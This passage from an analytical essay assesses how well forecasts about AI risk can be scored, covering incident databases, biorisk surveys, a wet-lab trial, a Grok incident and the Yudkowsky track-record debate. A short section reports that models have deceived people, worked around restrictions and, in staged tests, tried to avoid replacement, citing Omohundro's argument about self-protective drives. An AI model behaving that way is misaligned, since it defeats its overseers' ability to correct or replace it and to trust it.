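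The 435 incidents of January 2026 are not directly comparable with these scenarios, because the older totals included hazards and came from the older sorting method, while the 435 excludes hazards. A direct comparison could suggest that the number had halved and the best case was coming true. The scenarios also have no probabilities, and together they allow for almost anything from a decline to a tripling of the 2024 peak.

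A fair score requires a forecast question that specifies the database, the definition of an incident and the date of the count. For example, it could ask how many incidents from 2026 the AI Incident Database will list on 1 July 2027. The forecast should also be compared with a simple benchmark, such as another rise of 55%. That would bring the 2026 total to about 560, so a forecast of 550 would show little more than an ability to extend a trend.

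### Named disasters

Forecasts of a particular disaster avoid the counting problem, but serious disasters are rare. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The crowd of 84 gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved No.

Like the crowd's 1% on the Millennium problems, this forecast scored almost perfectly on an easy question. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 5%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the odds in favour of the first forecaster improve by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04. Moving from even odds to 20 to one would take about 73 unrelated disasters that didn't happen.

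Forecasts for later years are much higher. Metaculus users have given an 80% chance that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. The Metaculus forecast is higher despite a deadline 19 years sooner. Its lower damage threshold and a different view of what "malfunction" covers may explain some of the gap, so neither forecast is a good benchmark for the other.

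### Risk ratings

The AI Digest survey also used OpenAI's risk ratings as a substitute for incidents. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. Respondents forecast whether each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The table adds Brier scores to the results that Epoch AI published.

| Area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
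|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Lapsed | – |

The three settled forecasts have an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The respondents took the risks of AI seriously, since three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

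The respondents were wrong about biology partly because of how the rating was worded. A model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that new threats would be too difficult, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked how much a model might help someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

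The persuasion question lapsed because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. If the organisers had counted it as a No because the rating never rose, the average score would have improved to 0.23. There were so few questions that this one decision determines whether the respondents did better or worse than a coin toss.

A company can also raise a rating when nobody has been harmed, or fail to raise one when it should. Some respondents expected OpenAI to avoid reporting increases, so their forecasts partly reflected how candid they thought the company would be. Reviewers also use these ratings to judge other forecasts. *AI 2027* described a model in late 2025 that could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons, and AI Futures Project judged this prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their biological risk levels. A reviewer who credited the scenario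 for this and also scored the survey question would count OpenAI's decision twice.

### Biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

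Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model within months of the survey.

The forecasts of an epidemic are almost impossible to check. A year without an epidemic is only 1.2% more likely if the annual risk is 0.3% than if it is 1.5%, so it would take nearly 250 such years to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

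It's also unclear whether experts raise their estimates when the condition comes true. In a later survey of 77 people, the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the virology test and the definition now also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain the result. But it's a reason not to assume that people will change their estimates as much as they predicted once AI has the capability they were asked about.

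#### The laboratory trial

The later survey also produced the best resolved forecasts on the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology. In mid-2025 Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had language models, some without their usual biological safeguards.

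| Share of novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, these results mean five people succeeded without language models and four with them. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was too high even allowing for chance.

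All the forecasters answered the same questions before seeing the results, so later information doesn't explain the superforecasters' lead. Their lead may still be luck, because the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. However, the superforecasters still had the lowest medians in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

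Experts thus predicted too late a date for AI's success on a virology test and too early a date for its help in a real laboratory. The common multiplier that explained the experts' lead in the 2022 tournament would not help here, because correcting one error would make the other worse.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would test whether the forecasters have become too cautious.

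### The end of extreme chatbot incidents

*AI 2027* also forecast that by late 2025, chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote excluded cases in which users had encouraged the chatbot.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. According to Stanford HAI, users had prompted it to do so, shortly after xAI relaxed its safety filters. The company removed the messages and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. The AI Futures Project calls this a potential counterexample but isn't sure how much it should count, because both the users and the chatbot contributed to it.

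The date is also a problem, since the scenario made its claim about late 2025 and the Grok incident happened in July. A strict reviewer could exclude the case on either ground, while a lenient one could count it as the kind of incident the writers had expected to disappear. If they had given their forecast an 80% probability, their Brier score would be 0.04 with the case excluded and 0.64 with it counted. A single clear case could prove such a forecast wrong, but a lack of reported cases can't confirm it, because most chatbot conversations are private.

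### Warnings without probabilities

Many of the best-known warnings about AI are even less specific. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers prevented it. In 2025 and 2026 AI developers reported models that deceived people, worked around restrictions or, in staged tests, tried to avoid replacement.

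The resemblance is striking, and Omohundro deserves credit for explaining early why such behaviour might arise. His claim is harder to credit as a forecast because he set no deadline. If nothing had happened by 2026, a supporter could have said that AI wasn't yet advanced enough. The claim also covered nearly all advanced goal-seeking systems, so reports about some models in some situations support only part of it.

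Credit also depends on what people with other theories would have expected. Someone who thought in 2008 that AI would learn by imitating people could have predicted deception too, without any theory of drives. Suppose Omohundro's argument implied an 80% chance of seeing deception by 2026, and a rival theory implied 40%. Seeing it would double the odds in favour of Omohundro's argument. But developers now run many tests meant to provoke deception. If those tests raise the two chances to 99% and 90%, seeing it increases the odds by only a tenth.

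Two warnings about deepfakes from the summer of 2018 show how much wording matters. Political Wire's *Will deepfakes disrupt the midterm elections* (2018) quotes the terms of a bet by Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale. She bet a cocktail that by the end of 2018, a deepfake would get more than two million views before being debunked and would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world. According to InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that deepfakes were probably less than five years away from fooling "the untrained ear and eye".

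| Warning | What would count | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008 | Self-protection and similar behaviour in advanced systems | None | None |
| Think tank, 2018 | Deepfakes that fool untrained people | About 2023 | "Likely" |
| Crootof, 2018 | Campaign disrupted by a deepfake with over 2 million views | End of 2018 | None, but a stake |

Crootof's bet is the easiest to settle, though two people could still disagree about whether a video had disrupted a campaign. The think tank's warning has a deadline but no threshold for how many people a deepfake must fool. By March 2025 fraudsters were using deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him. The danger was clearly real by then, but this case doesn't show whether it was already real by 2023.

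### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

A reviewer also needs to know what else the same person predicted. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) tried to provide some of that record for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about the subject for a long time.

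Two of Garfinkel's examples had deadlines that have passed, and neither predicted technology arrived in time. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought people would almost certainly misuse it, probably causing human extinction. In 2001 his institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

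Other examples are less clear. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team creating an AI in a basement with little computing power. The AI would then rapidly improve itself and transform the world. Garfinkel replied that huge amounts of computing power and data had since proved central to progress. That is evidence against the basement scenario, but it doesn't settle how suddenly a more advanced AI might improve. Garfinkel also listed arguments that he thought Yudkowsky had trusted too much, but these are disagreements about reasoning more than failed forecasts.

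The 1999 forecast looks less eccentric beside others from the time. In the same essay, Yudkowsky reported that Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology, expected it around 2013. Yudkowsky's date was only three years earlier, so his confidence in disaster set him apart. Hanson's record in the 2008 debate also has a flaw. He had praised Cyc, a project that tried to build AI from hand-written facts, which Garfinkel considers a dead end.

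#### Cherry-picking and old forecasts

Garfinkel openly called his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes cherry-picked. A critic could list five failures for someone who made 50 forecasts or for someone who made six, so such a list can show that Yudkowsky has made serious mistakes but not how often. A fuller record would include successes such as his olympiad forecast.

Garfinkel later admitted that the post should have explained how he chose the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the cases that came to mind. He conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky, but he still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions.

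Critics objected that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his earliest work and that the 2001 forecast was labelled only a guess. Changing one's mind is good evidence of learning, but the original forecast stays on the record. A reply under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* defended using such old examples on the grounds that they are less ambiguous than recent ones. That is true, but it means the easiest forecasts to score are those Yudkowsky made when he was youngest.

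Nobody would be alive to score an extinction warning that came true, so every such warning that a reviewer can score will be a false alarm. The fairest way to judge the 1999 forecast is to score its date for nanotechnology, which a reviewer could have found correct, and leave its extinction forecast out of the average.

#### Good ideas and good probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that others have cleaner records mainly because they never made big claims. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident. He would correct for that but still give Yudkowsky's general view a lot of weight, because he saw learning which ideas to take seriously as the main benefit of listening to such people.

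Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. He added that people who are first to adopt a theory may be attached to it, and that "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident". A reviewer who gives extra credit for earliness alone would also reward overconfidence.

The two men were partly talking about different uses of a forecast. Whether Yudkowsky's probabilities are double what they should be may not matter much to a researcher looking for neglected problems, but it can matter enormously to someone dividing money between causes. Another commenter gave the example of work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases, which is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If the chance of extinction from AI is 99.99%, that work matters in one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them and is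 5,000 times as valuable.
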